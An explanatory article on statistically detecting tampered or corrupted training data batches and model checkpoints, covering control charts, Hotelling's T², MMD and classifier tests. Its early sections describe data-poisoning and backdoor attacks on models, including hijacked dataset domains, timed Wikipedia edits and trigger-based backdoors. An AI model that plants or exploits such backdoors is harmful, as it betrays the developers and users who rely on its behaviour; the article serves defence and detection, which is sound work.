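# Statistical detection of anomalous or tampered training data batches and model checkpoints

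## What can go wrong with training data and checkpoints, and what does a statistical check look for?

Developers build a machine learning model by running a program over a very large number of examples and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. They save the weights to disk at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The examples and checkpoints may be damaged, or someone may have altered them on purpose. One way to catch this is statistical detection, in which an engineer summarises trusted data or weights in numbers, measures each new item in the same way, and flags any that differ by more than ordinary variation would explain. Factories have inspected their output on this principle since the 1920s. It is harder to apply in machine learning, partly because a model has so many weights to measure and partly because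 training is supposed to change them.

### From collected data to a saved model

Outsiders can tamper with training data before the developer receives it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two ways to do this. The first exploits the fact that some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, some of them on domains whose owners have let them lapse. An attacker who buys one of those domains controls what later downloaders receive from it. The guidance estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. The second targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to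 undo the change. The guidance estimates that as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this.

The developer then filters the raw material, removes duplicates and adds labels where the task needs them. If the material is text, the developer also splits it into tokens, the short pieces of words that a language model processes. At this stage, a carelessly written script or an employee with write access can damage the data by attaching labels to the wrong rows or changing a unit of measurement.

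A batch can mean a delivery of data, such as this week's crawl or a file from a supplier, or the set of examples that a model processes together in one training step. Training batches can be very large. For the language model Trinity Large, they began at 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The distinction matters for detection because the software shuffles deliveries before training. If one example in a thousand is bad and the shuffle is good, each step of that size receives about 12 bad examples, and no step stands out from its neighbours. Inspecting the delivery before the shuffle would give a better chance of finding them.

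During a training step, the model makes predictions for the batch, and the software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong they were. The software then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and amount of change to each weight that would lower the loss. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. While making predictions, the model also turns each input into vectors of intermediate numbers, called internal activations. Such a vector is the input's representation, and inputs that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations. All of these quantities can be measured, and any of them can be wrong because of a software bug, an edit to the training code, or a faulty chip that returns a wrong result without an error message (silent data corruption).

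Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and sometimes the optimizer's state. Later work that uses the checkpoint inherits whatever is in it. In a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter language model, the open-source project Marin reports that training became severely unstable after 80,000 steps, so the team went back to the checkpoint from that point and continued with a modified architecture. If those weights had contained a hidden flaw, the next 80,000 steps would have started from it. Many developers also start from a checkpoint published by another organisation. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how a security researcher gave a downloadable model a backdoor in about an hour for under $100.

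### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The standard official vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST. It uses the word a little more widely, to cover both "data poisoning" and "model poisoning", in which attackers alter the model itself. It also classifies attacks by aim. Some degrade a model's overall performance. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter, which learned continuously from new mail. This kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for only a few chosen inputs, so it barely affects those figures.

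A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the earliest version, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class and handled other images normally. Later attackers left the labels correct, which makes the poisoning harder for an inspector to find but usually takes more poisoned examples. Backdoors in language models work the same way, with a word or phrase as the trigger. When Microsoft introduced a backdoor scanner in February 2026, it distinguished backdoors from malicious code in a model's files. Malware scanners look for such code, but a backdoor exists only in the weights, and the model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

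### Four causes of an odd reading

When a monitor reports an unusual gradient norm, or a new delivery of data looks unlike the last twenty, tampering is one possible cause, but probably not the most common one.

Accidental corruption can begin with errors too small to notice. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on about a thousand processors at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A timing flaw in one low-level routine occasionally corrupted a few elements of the gradient on a single processor, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. At step 3,080 the faulty run still matched a correct one exactly. One step later its loss, which was between 4 and 5, was off by 0.00001. By the time the loss curves had visibly separated, most of the processors held wrong numbers. An alert on the gradient norm eventually went off, but expert developers then spent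 five days rerunning the job and swapping components without finding the cause.

The same company, ByteDance, has also alleged tampering. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that the intern altered code in June and July of that year out of anger over how resources were allocated, and that the damage stayed within one research project. Although this is only the plaintiff's account, the case shows that developers have to consider people who already have access, as well as strangers on the web.

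Drift is change over time in what is normal, and much of it is harmless or even planned. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens in three phases, shifting the data mix from general web text toward code, mathematics and science. It also raised the batch size by a third during training. An engineer who profiled normal batches in the first phase could expect third-phase batches to look anomalous, even though the changes were planned.

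The remaining cause of unusual readings is chance. Documents vary enormously in length, and Arcee's original software fed long ones into training in consecutive pieces, so a perfectly good document occasionally took up an outsized share of a batch. In a small internal experiment, the gradient norm under this scheme had a kurtosis of 187. Kurtosis measures how prone a quantity is to extreme values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Drawing pieces from randomly chosen documents reduced the figure to 14.6, which is still far from a bell curve. An engineer who assumed a bell curve when setting an alarm would keep seeing readings that were supposed to be nearly impossible. Checkpoints also vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with only the random seed changed, which controls things like the order of the data. The runs came out largely alike,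 with some exceptions. A reference profile therefore has to allow for differences between sound checkpoints from the same recipe.

The shape of a change is a weak guide to its cause. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. But its own examples of drift include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen abruptly, and the ByteDance bug developed gradually from a difference in the fifth decimal place. In a more confusing case at Marin, the training loss shifted to a new level near step 190,000 while the loss on held-out validation data did not change. The team associated this pattern with a planned change of data mix, but nobody had changed the mix. They traced the shift to a weak shuffling method that had produced long stretches of related examples.

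Even a confirmed backdoor-like flaw may not have been planted deliberately. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" Trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from misleading regularities in untampered data, such as cows that always stand on grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these much like a planted trigger. A statistical alarm therefore shows an investigator where to start looking, but finding the cause usually takes other evidence, such as access logs or a rerun.

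### What a hash settles

Checking whether a file has changed since it was published needs no statistics. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. If a publisher posts the hash of a dataset or checkpoint, preferably signed, a downloader can recompute the hash and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher hashed. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this check as a basic defence against hijacked domains, because an image swapped after publication will fail it.

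A matching hash doesn't show that the file was sound when it was hashed. The Marin team discovered this by accident when a bundle of mathematics data stored on its cluster turned out to contain test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. After storing the bundle, the team had changed its preprocessing to drop the file containing the questions, but the training job read the stored copy. Unexpectedly, the leak hurt performance, and under one standard prompt format the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. A hash taken when the team stored the bundle would have matched throughout.

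Often there is no trustworthy hash to compare a file with. Freshly crawled web pages have no original, approved version, as the NSA guidance points out, and they change all the time for innocent reasons. A new checkpoint has the same problem, because training is supposed to change the weights and nobody can know the right values without running the training again. Statistical checks are useful mainly in these cases, because they examine a file's contents and can be applied to a file nobody has seen before. They are much less certain than a hash, and they may have very little evidence to work with. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes research showing that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

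### Detection as a hypothesis test

A statistical check starts by assuming that the new batch or checkpoint came from the same process as the trusted ones. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. To test it, the tester needs a reference profile of the trusted items, a score for how far a new item lies from that profile, and a score threshold for flagging it.

Marin's training software contained a simple example. At each step it looked at the size of the weight update and compared it with the average, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, over a rolling window of 128 steps. The score of an update of size x is then

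s = (x − μ) / σ

and the software skipped any update that scored above 2. If update sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of perfectly normal steps would exceed that limit by luck. Over 80,000 steps that comes to roughly 1,800 skipped updates with nothing the matter. Skipping an update costs little, so a low threshold was affordable. It would be a poor choice if every flag meant that an engineer had to stop the run and investigate.

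At any threshold, a test can flag a normal item or pass a bad one by mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of normal items that the test flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of bad items that it flags. In an invented example, ten normal batches score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6, and four bad batches score 1.0, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.5.

| Flag scores above | Normal batches flagged | False-positive rate | Bad batches flagged | True-positive rate |
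|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 2.0 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed problems, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off when comparing numbers between two training runs. A looser tolerance reduced false alarms but also hid small, systematic errors caused by real bugs. To reduce both kinds of error, the tester needs a better score or a better profile.

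Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The AUROC equals the probability that a random bad item scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 10 = 40 pairs of a bad and a normal batch. The bad batch that scores 1.0 ranks above five of the normal batches, and the other three rank above eight, nine and ten. The bad batch therefore scores higher in 32 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.8.

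The practical value of an AUROC of 0.8 depends on how rare bad batches are. Suppose 10 batches in 10,000 are bad and the threshold is 2.0. At the rates in the table, the test would catch 5 of the bad batches and raise 999 false alarms, so about one flag in 200 would be right. The operator of a large pipeline therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that the test will catch many bad batches at that rate. In the table, the only threshold with no false alarms misses three out of four bad batches.

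## How is a data batch compared with a reference profile?

Marin's check on update sizes compared a single number with its recent average. But a data batch has many properties worth measuring, and they tend to rise and fall together, so a useful score has to combine them. The standard method comes from factory quality control. An engineer chooses several features, summarises trusted batches by their mean and covariance matrix, and scores each new batch by its distance from that mean.

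### Choosing the features

For a batch of text, the features might be the average number of characters and tokens per document, the share of duplicates and the share of documents in each language. Each batch then becomes a short row of numbers. Raw data is harder to test. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to its open-source library, notes that even a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 dimensions. It suggests compressing the data first, for instance by running each example through a trained model and keeping the model's representation of it. For text, it advises against testing raw strings or tokens because they don't reflect what the text means.

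A test can detect only changes that affect the chosen features. For example, a test of document length can't detect swapped labels, because swapping them leaves the documents the same length. Another option, which DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes for a different software library, is to monitor the uncertainty of a trained model's predictions. This ignores changes that make no difference to the model, such as slightly different lighting in photographs, but it also misses data that the model gets wrong with confidence.

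Seldon warns against training the feature extractor on the same examples that later serve as the reference. The extractor may fit those examples too closely, and the detector will then be too sensitive to any new data. The usual remedy is to split the trusted data in two, train the extractor on one part and build the reference profile from the other.

### Summarising the trusted batches

Suppose the engineer has m trusted batches and has measured p features on each. The mean vector, μ, holds the average of each feature. The covariance matrix, S, is a table with p rows and p columns. Its entry for features j and k is

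s_jk = Σᵢ (x_ij − μ_j)(x_ik − μ_k) / (m − 1)

where x_ij is the value of feature j in batch i. On the diagonal, where j and k are the same, this is the feature's variance. Elsewhere it is positive if the two features tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* describes two problems with setting separate limits on each feature, which is simpler than using covariances. First, false alarms accumulate across features. With limits at three standard deviations, a normal batch has a 0.27% chance of crossing the limits for any one feature, so with 50 independent features the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973⁵⁰, or about 13%. Wider limits would fix this but make the checks less sensitive. Second, separate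 limits cannot detect an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary.

### Distance in units of normal variation

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new batch x from the reference mean is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With one feature, D² is the square of the batch's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. With several features, S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal batches vary less.

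Take two features, the average number of characters per document and the average number of tokens per document. Longer documents have more of both, so suppose that the correlation is 0.9, and rescale each feature to a variance of 1. The matrix and its inverse are then

S = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]  and  S⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For a deviation of (a, b), the formula works out as

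D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

A batch that is two standard deviations high on both characters and tokens, (2, 2), scores (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2. A batch that is two standard deviations high on characters and two low on tokens, (2, −2), scores (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. If the features follow a joint bell curve, about one normal batch in eight scores above 4.2, but only one in a thousand scores above 13.8. The (2, 2) batch just has rather long documents. In the (2, −2) batch, long documents have produced strangely few tokens, perhaps because a tokenizer setting changed or a script cut off the token lists. In both batches, each feature taken alone is only two standard deviations from its mean, which is not remarkable.

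*Multivariate Control Charts* analyzes factory data with 20 groups of four items and two measurements per item, whose correlation is about 0.92. Two groups crossed the joint limit although neither measurement looked unusual on its own chart. After those groups were removed and the profile was recalculated, a third group crossed the new limit, because the first two had stretched the profile enough to hide it. An engineer building a profile from past data batches should expect the same problem, but should look for a cause before discarding a batch, because repeated trimming can otherwise narrow the profile until ordinary batches fail.

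### Hotelling's T² and its thresholds

So far each batch has been a single row of numbers. If the engineer measures the features on individual examples instead, a batch of n examples supplies n rows with an average of x̄. Hotelling's T² compares that average with the reference mean:

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ)

In this version, S measures how individual examples vary, and the factor n is there because averages vary less than single examples. When n is 1, T² reduces to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

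The cutoff of 13.8 comes from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each feature. It is exact when the data follow a joint bell curve and the engineer knows the true mean and covariance matrix. It is also a good approximation when the reference is so large that errors in estimating them hardly matter. With a smaller reference, those errors add to the scores of normal batches, and the threshold has to be higher. For a single new row and a profile estimated from m trusted rows, PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart* gives the limit as

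limit = [p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p))] × F

where F is the chosen percentile of the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom.

| Trusted batches in a two-feature profile | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23.0 |
| 200 | 14.5 |
| Unlimited (chi-squared) | 13.8 |

Using a threshold of 13.8 with only 20 trusted batches would flag about 0.9% of normal batches, nearly nine times the intended rate. The formula also requires more trusted batches than features, since otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage can remove this requirement, but with a tradeoff that depends on the number of dimensions.

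This limit applies only to new batches. The batches used to build the profile shifted its mean and covariance toward their own values, so they score lower and need a lower limit. For the factory data, the limit was 11.0 for the original 20 groups, and the corresponding formula gives 12.2 for future groups.

All these limits also assume bell curves. Averages over many examples are closer to a bell curve than single examples are, but they approach it slowly when extreme values are common, as they were in Arcee's gradient norms. An engineer with enough history can instead set the limit at a percentile of the scores from trusted batches that were not used to build the profile. Estimating a 99.9% limit this way takes several thousand such batches.

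Because T² grows with n, a very large batch can fail over a trivial difference. In *Comparison of Off-the-Shelf Methods and a Hotelling Multidimensional Approximation* (Navarro-Cerdán, Ortiz Castelló and Millán Escrivá, 2024), a shift of 8% of a standard deviation was enough for a significant result when 3,000 new examples were compared with 7,000 reference examples on two synthetic features. Real deliveries often differ by that much for harmless reasons, such as a different mix of websites. If batch means naturally vary by 5% of a standard deviation on one feature, more than half of normal batches of 12,288 examples would exceed the 99.9% cutoff, because the cutoff allows only for the variation that comes from drawing examples at random. It is safer to treat each batch as one row and use past batches to estimate how much batches normally vary.

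DataEval's library caps the sample size in one test's formula at 75 to keep the test from being oversensitive. With the cap, only shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations or more raise an alarm.

A test on the batch mean can miss a few bad examples in a large batch. Suppose 12 of the 12,288 examples are bad, each five standard deviations above the reference mean on one feature. Together they move the batch mean by 0.005 standard deviations, which adds about 0.3 to T², while the 99.9% cutoff for one feature is 10.8. Scored one at a time, each bad example would have a T² of about 25 and be flagged, but about 12 normal examples would also be flagged by chance. DataEval therefore treats checks on whole batches and checks on single examples as separate tools, and recommends both.

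### Main directions and residuals

When an engineer measures hundreds of features, many of them nearly duplicate one another. Principal component analysis replaces them with new directions, ordered by how much the trusted batches vary along each. In the two-feature example, characters and tokens rise together along the first direction, which has a variance of 1.9. Along the second, one rises while the other falls, and the variance is only 0.1. Both deviations have a squared length of 8, so dividing by the variance in each direction gives the two scores, 8/1.9 = 4.2 and 8/0.1 = 80.

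MacGregor and Kourti, chemical engineers at McMaster University, reviewed this approach in 1995, when process computers had begun to record large numbers of variables in chemical plants. The engineer keeps the first few directions, which describe most of the normal variation, and computes two scores. One is T² within the main directions:

T²_k = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_k²/λ_k

where t₁ is the batch's position along the first direction, λ₁ is the normal variance in that direction, and k is the number of directions kept. As SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure* notes, this suits highly correlated variables, whose full matrix is close to having no inverse. The other score is the residual, the part of the batch that the main directions cannot reproduce. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* defines it as the sum of the squared errors over all the features:

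Q = e₁² + e₂² + … + e_p²

Either score alone can miss a serious fault. If the engineer keeps only the main direction in the two-feature example, the 99.9% limits are 10.8 for T² and about 1.1 for the residual.

| Batch | Deviation | T² in the main direction | Residual Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents with too few tokens | (2, −2) | 0 | 8 |
| Whole books instead of web pages | (5, 5) | 26.3 | 0 |

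The batch with too few tokens lies exactly at the mean of the main direction, so T² does not detect it. The books are far longer than anything in the reference, but they have the usual ratio of characters to tokens, so their residual is zero and the residual chart does not detect them. An engineer therefore needs both charts.

### Comparing whole distributions

Even with both charts, some faults can go undetected because they leave every average unchanged. Suppose a faulty script pairs each document's character count with another document's token count, much like the mislabelled rows mentioned earlier. This removes the relationship between the two columns, but each column still contains the same numbers, so its mean and variance are unchanged. T² on the batch mean is therefore zero, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one feature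 in two samples, shows no difference in either column.

An engineer who suspects this kind of fault can check for it using the covariance matrix of the examples within the batch. *Multivariate Control Charts* recommends tracking the matrix's determinant, a single number that summarises the joint spread. For two features with unit variances, the determinant is 0.19 when their correlation is 0.9 and 1 when they are uncorrelated. For faults that nobody has thought of, engineers can use tests that compare entire distributions and don't assume a bell curve.

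#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the examples. The kernel equals 1 for identical examples and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. The test statistic is

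MMD² = (average k within the batch) + (average k within the reference) − 2 × (average k between the two)

leaving out comparisons of an example with itself. If the two sets come from the same distribution, examples are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

A small example shows how MMD differs from comparing means. If the reference points are −0.5 and 0.5 and the batch points are −2 and 2, both means are 0. With σ set to 1, the average similarity is 0.607 within the reference, almost 0 within the batch and 0.184 between them, so MMD² is about 0.24. This value reflects the batch's wider spread, though four points are too few to conclude that the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some kernels lack this property. For example, a polynomial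 kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis.

To set the threshold, the engineer pools the batch and the reference, shuffles the pool, splits it into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD², doing this B times. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) gives the exact rule for a false-positive rate of α. The engineer ranks the real value and the B shuffled values together from largest to smallest, and flags the batch if the real value exceeds the one at position α(B + 1), rounded up. With 199 shuffles and a rate of 5%, the real value must exceed the tenth largest of the 200 values. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 shuffles.

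*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this works for samples of any size because the pooled examples are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Their order carries no information, so the real split is statistically equivalent to a random one. Exchangeability fails if the examples in a batch resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data. Marin's poorly shuffled stretches of related examples would probably have triggered such a test even though every document in them was sound.

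The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. Comparing 12,288 sequences with a reference of the same size involves about 300 million pairs. Gretton and colleagues also give a version that uses only a small fraction of the pairs, which runs in linear time and needs almost no memory but gives noisier results. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) removes the shuffling, which makes the test hundreds of times faster but reduces its power by a factor of about √2. Monitoring usually involves a small batch and a large reference, and *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that many existing methods assume equal sizes. Discarding reference data to meet that assumption weakens the test, so the paper extends the theory to unequal sizes.

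#### A classifier as a test

An engineer can train a classifier to tell the new batch from the reference instead of choosing a kernel. If the classifier beats guessing on held-out examples, the two sets differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The engineer takes equal numbers of examples from each set, labels them by origin, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy on n held-out examples is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

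With 1,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points. The accuracy threshold is 52.6% for a false-positive rate of 5%, and 54.9% for a rate of 0.1%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive a formula for the test's power, which is its true-positive rate. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the formula gives a power of about 94% at the 5% false-positive rate but only 53% at the 0.1% rate. With 4,000 held-out examples, the power at the 0.1% rate rises above 99%.

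One experiment compared papers from different subject areas of a machine learning conference, using 138 to 394 held-out examples. A small neural network detected the difference in nearly every trial for all five pairs of subjects. The full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, and the linear-time version in 24% to 97%.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that this method's training examples cannot count toward the result, which makes the test a poor fit for small samples. It adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic, because each answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy is also distorted when the samples differ in size. With nine reference examples for every new one, a classifier that always answers "reference" is right 90% of the time. DataEval's version instead reports the AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, and rotates the held-out part so that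 every example is held out in turn.

The result also depends on the classifier. In the mismatched-columns example, a linear classifier would do little better than chance at separating the two sets, because they have the same means. A flexible classifier could detect the difference, but it would also detect harmless ones, such as a crawl date in the page footer. Unless the engineer removes those first, the test will probably raise an alarm on every delivery.

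#### Data-depth charts

Data depth measures how central a point is within a cloud of reference points. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, used several definitions of depth to monitor the representations that a network computes for incoming examples. Mahalanobis depth is 1/(1 + D²), where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the two measures rank points identically. Halfspace depth is the smallest share of reference points on one side of any flat boundary through the point. Projection depth is based on the direction in which the point is most extreme.

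Under any definition of depth, the chart plots the share of reference points that are no deeper than the new example, and it flags the example if that share is 5% or less. The threshold is based on rank, so the data don't have to be normally distributed. For a batch, the engineer averages the shares of its examples and applies a limit that depends on the batch size.

An experiment with an image classifier shows how much a rank depends on the choice of reference. The classifier was trained on ten classes and represented each image with 16 numbers. The reference images for each class came from the training data. The classifier was then tested on normal images it had not seen and on 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, which belonged to none of its classes. The intended false-positive rate was 5%.

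| Reference images per class | Normal images flagged | Foreign images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, most confidently classified | 47–54% | 89–93% |
| 4,000, most confidently classified | 30–37% | 73–83% |
| 2,000 to 4,000, chosen at random | 18–23% | 58–65% |

The ranges cover the different definitions of depth. Even the random references produced about four times the intended rate of false alarms. Part of the excess came from images that the network had misclassified, because the chart compared them with the wrong class. Another likely reason, which Seldon warns about, is that the network had been trained on the reference images, so their representations may have been tidier than those of new images. Averaging over batches of five made false alarms more frequent, because it removes random noise but leaves any systematic mismatch in place. The charts then caught all the batches of foreign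 images but also flagged 71% to 76% of the normal batches.

### What each test detects and costs

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T² on the mean | A shifted mean, including an unusual combination of ordinary values | Inverting the covariance matrix, with time growing as the cube of the number of features | Roughly bell-shaped averages and a well-estimated covariance matrix |
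| Principal component scores | Large moves along the main directions, and departures from them | Two charts and a choice of how many directions to keep | Normal variation lies mostly along a few straight directions |
| MMD | Any difference in distribution, given enough examples | Comparisons grow with the square of the number of examples | Independent examples and a suitable kernel width |
| Classifier | Any difference that the classifier can learn | Training at least one model per check, and holding back examples | Independent examples and no harmless giveaways |
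| Depth chart | Points far from the centre, from a shift or a wider spread | Over 10 seconds per example for most depths, with 16 features and 3,000 reference points | The reference resembles normal data that the network has not seen |

If the likely fault is a shifted mean and the data are close to bell-shaped, T² needs fewer examples to detect it than the broader tests, which are meant to detect any difference. It also takes little enough compute to run on every batch. But T² and depth charts both miss some gross faults. If a script fills a batch with copies of one very typical document, the batch's mean barely moves and every example looks deep. MMD and a classifier would easily detect that fault.

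### Tracing a flag to its features

To see which features made a score high, the engineer can split T² into one contribution per feature. If d is the deviation from the mean, feature i contributes d_i multiplied by the i-th entry of S⁻¹d, and the contributions add up to T². For the (2, −2) batch, characters and tokens contribute 40 each. Navarro-Cerdán and colleagues report a related measure as percentages and let users give more weight to the features that matter most to them. The residual Q is simpler to split because each squared error already belongs to one feature.

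With MMD, an engineer can find the examples to read first by using what Gretton and colleagues call a "witness function", which is a point's average similarity to one set minus its average similarity to the other. It is furthest from zero where the two sets differ most, so the examples with the most extreme values are the most useful to read. With a classifier, the examples it most confidently assigns to the new batch are the least like the reference, and a simple model's weights indicate which features it relied on. Seldon's library includes a detector for this purpose, called "spot-the-diff".

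None of these methods can determine which of two correlated features is wrong. Suppose the token count is three standard deviations above the mean and the character count is exactly average. The score is 47, and the split assigns all of it to the token count. A tokenizer bug that produced too many tokens would produce this result. But the documents might also be long, in which case the token count is right and the character count is too low. To tell which happened, the engineer has to open some of the documents and count their tokens and characters.

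## How well do such checks catch faulty data in working pipelines?

Investigating an alarm takes an engineer's time, so a team will keep using a check only if enough of its alarms are real. Evaluations on real data suggest that the checks catch large faults affecting most of a batch, but miss many smaller ones when the false-positive rate is kept low enough for a team to tolerate. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidental faults rather than deliberate tampering.

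### False alarms from thousands of tests

The simplest way to monitor a batch is to test every feature separately. With 1,000 independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, a good batch produces 10 false alarms on average. The chance of no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the features are correlated, the average is still 10, but the alarms come in bursts because related features cross their limits together.

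According to *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on monitoring particle detectors, the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider automatically checks tens of thousands of histograms per minute. At a 1% false-positive rate, every 10,000 histograms would produce 100 false alarms.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a batch near 1%, each of 1,000 tests must have a false-positive rate of 0.001%. For scores that follow a bell curve, this raises the alarm threshold from 2.6 standard deviations to 4.4. A test that caught 82% of faults that shift a feature by 3.5 standard deviations would then catch only 18%.

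*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple rule that engineers at Meta tried, which sent an alert whenever any feature's completeness, the share of its values that are not missing, fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

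Small batches can cause false alarms even when the data has few features. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with 14 features. Every batch came from the same unchanged data, so any alarm was false. One detector, the population stability index, compares histograms and is often used by lenders. At its customary threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. Small samples make histograms uneven by chance, and the customary threshold doesn't allow for this. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms for other detectors, but the paper's tables give identical figures with and without it, so the size of any benefit can't be determined from this experiment.

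### Grouping features at Instagram

Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE to reduce false alarms. They tested it on summer 2022 data from two Instagram pipelines. Each dataset covered about a month and had at least 20,000 features. The pipelines frequently retrained models that predict whether a user will click on recommended media, and a check had to catch bad data before a retrained model went into use.

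GATE treats each day's data as one batch. For every feature it computes six summaries:

- completeness
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the number of distinct values
- the share taken by the most common value
- the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's

It then calculates how many standard deviations each summary is from its average over the previous seven days. A day's raw data can reach several petabytes, so working from summaries keeps the computation in later steps manageable.

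Next, GATE groups features whose summaries rise and fall together and averages the size of the deviations within each group. It compares these averages with those from the most similar earlier days, leaving out days known to be bad, and raises an alert if even those differ greatly.

The grouping matters because many features are near-duplicates. A pipeline may record separately whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds and five seconds, so a harmless change in viewing habits can set off alerts for all three. Averaging also reduces the effect of isolated odd readings. Suppose one feature in a group of 50 is five standard deviations from normal and the other 49 vary as usual, with an average deviation of 0.8. The group's average is then (5 + 49 × 0.8)/50, or about 0.9, which is unremarkable. A fault that moved all 50 by three standard deviations would raise it to about 3.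 But averaging can also hide a real fault in a single feature. Meta could accept this because its models usually tolerate a broken feature if it is unimportant.

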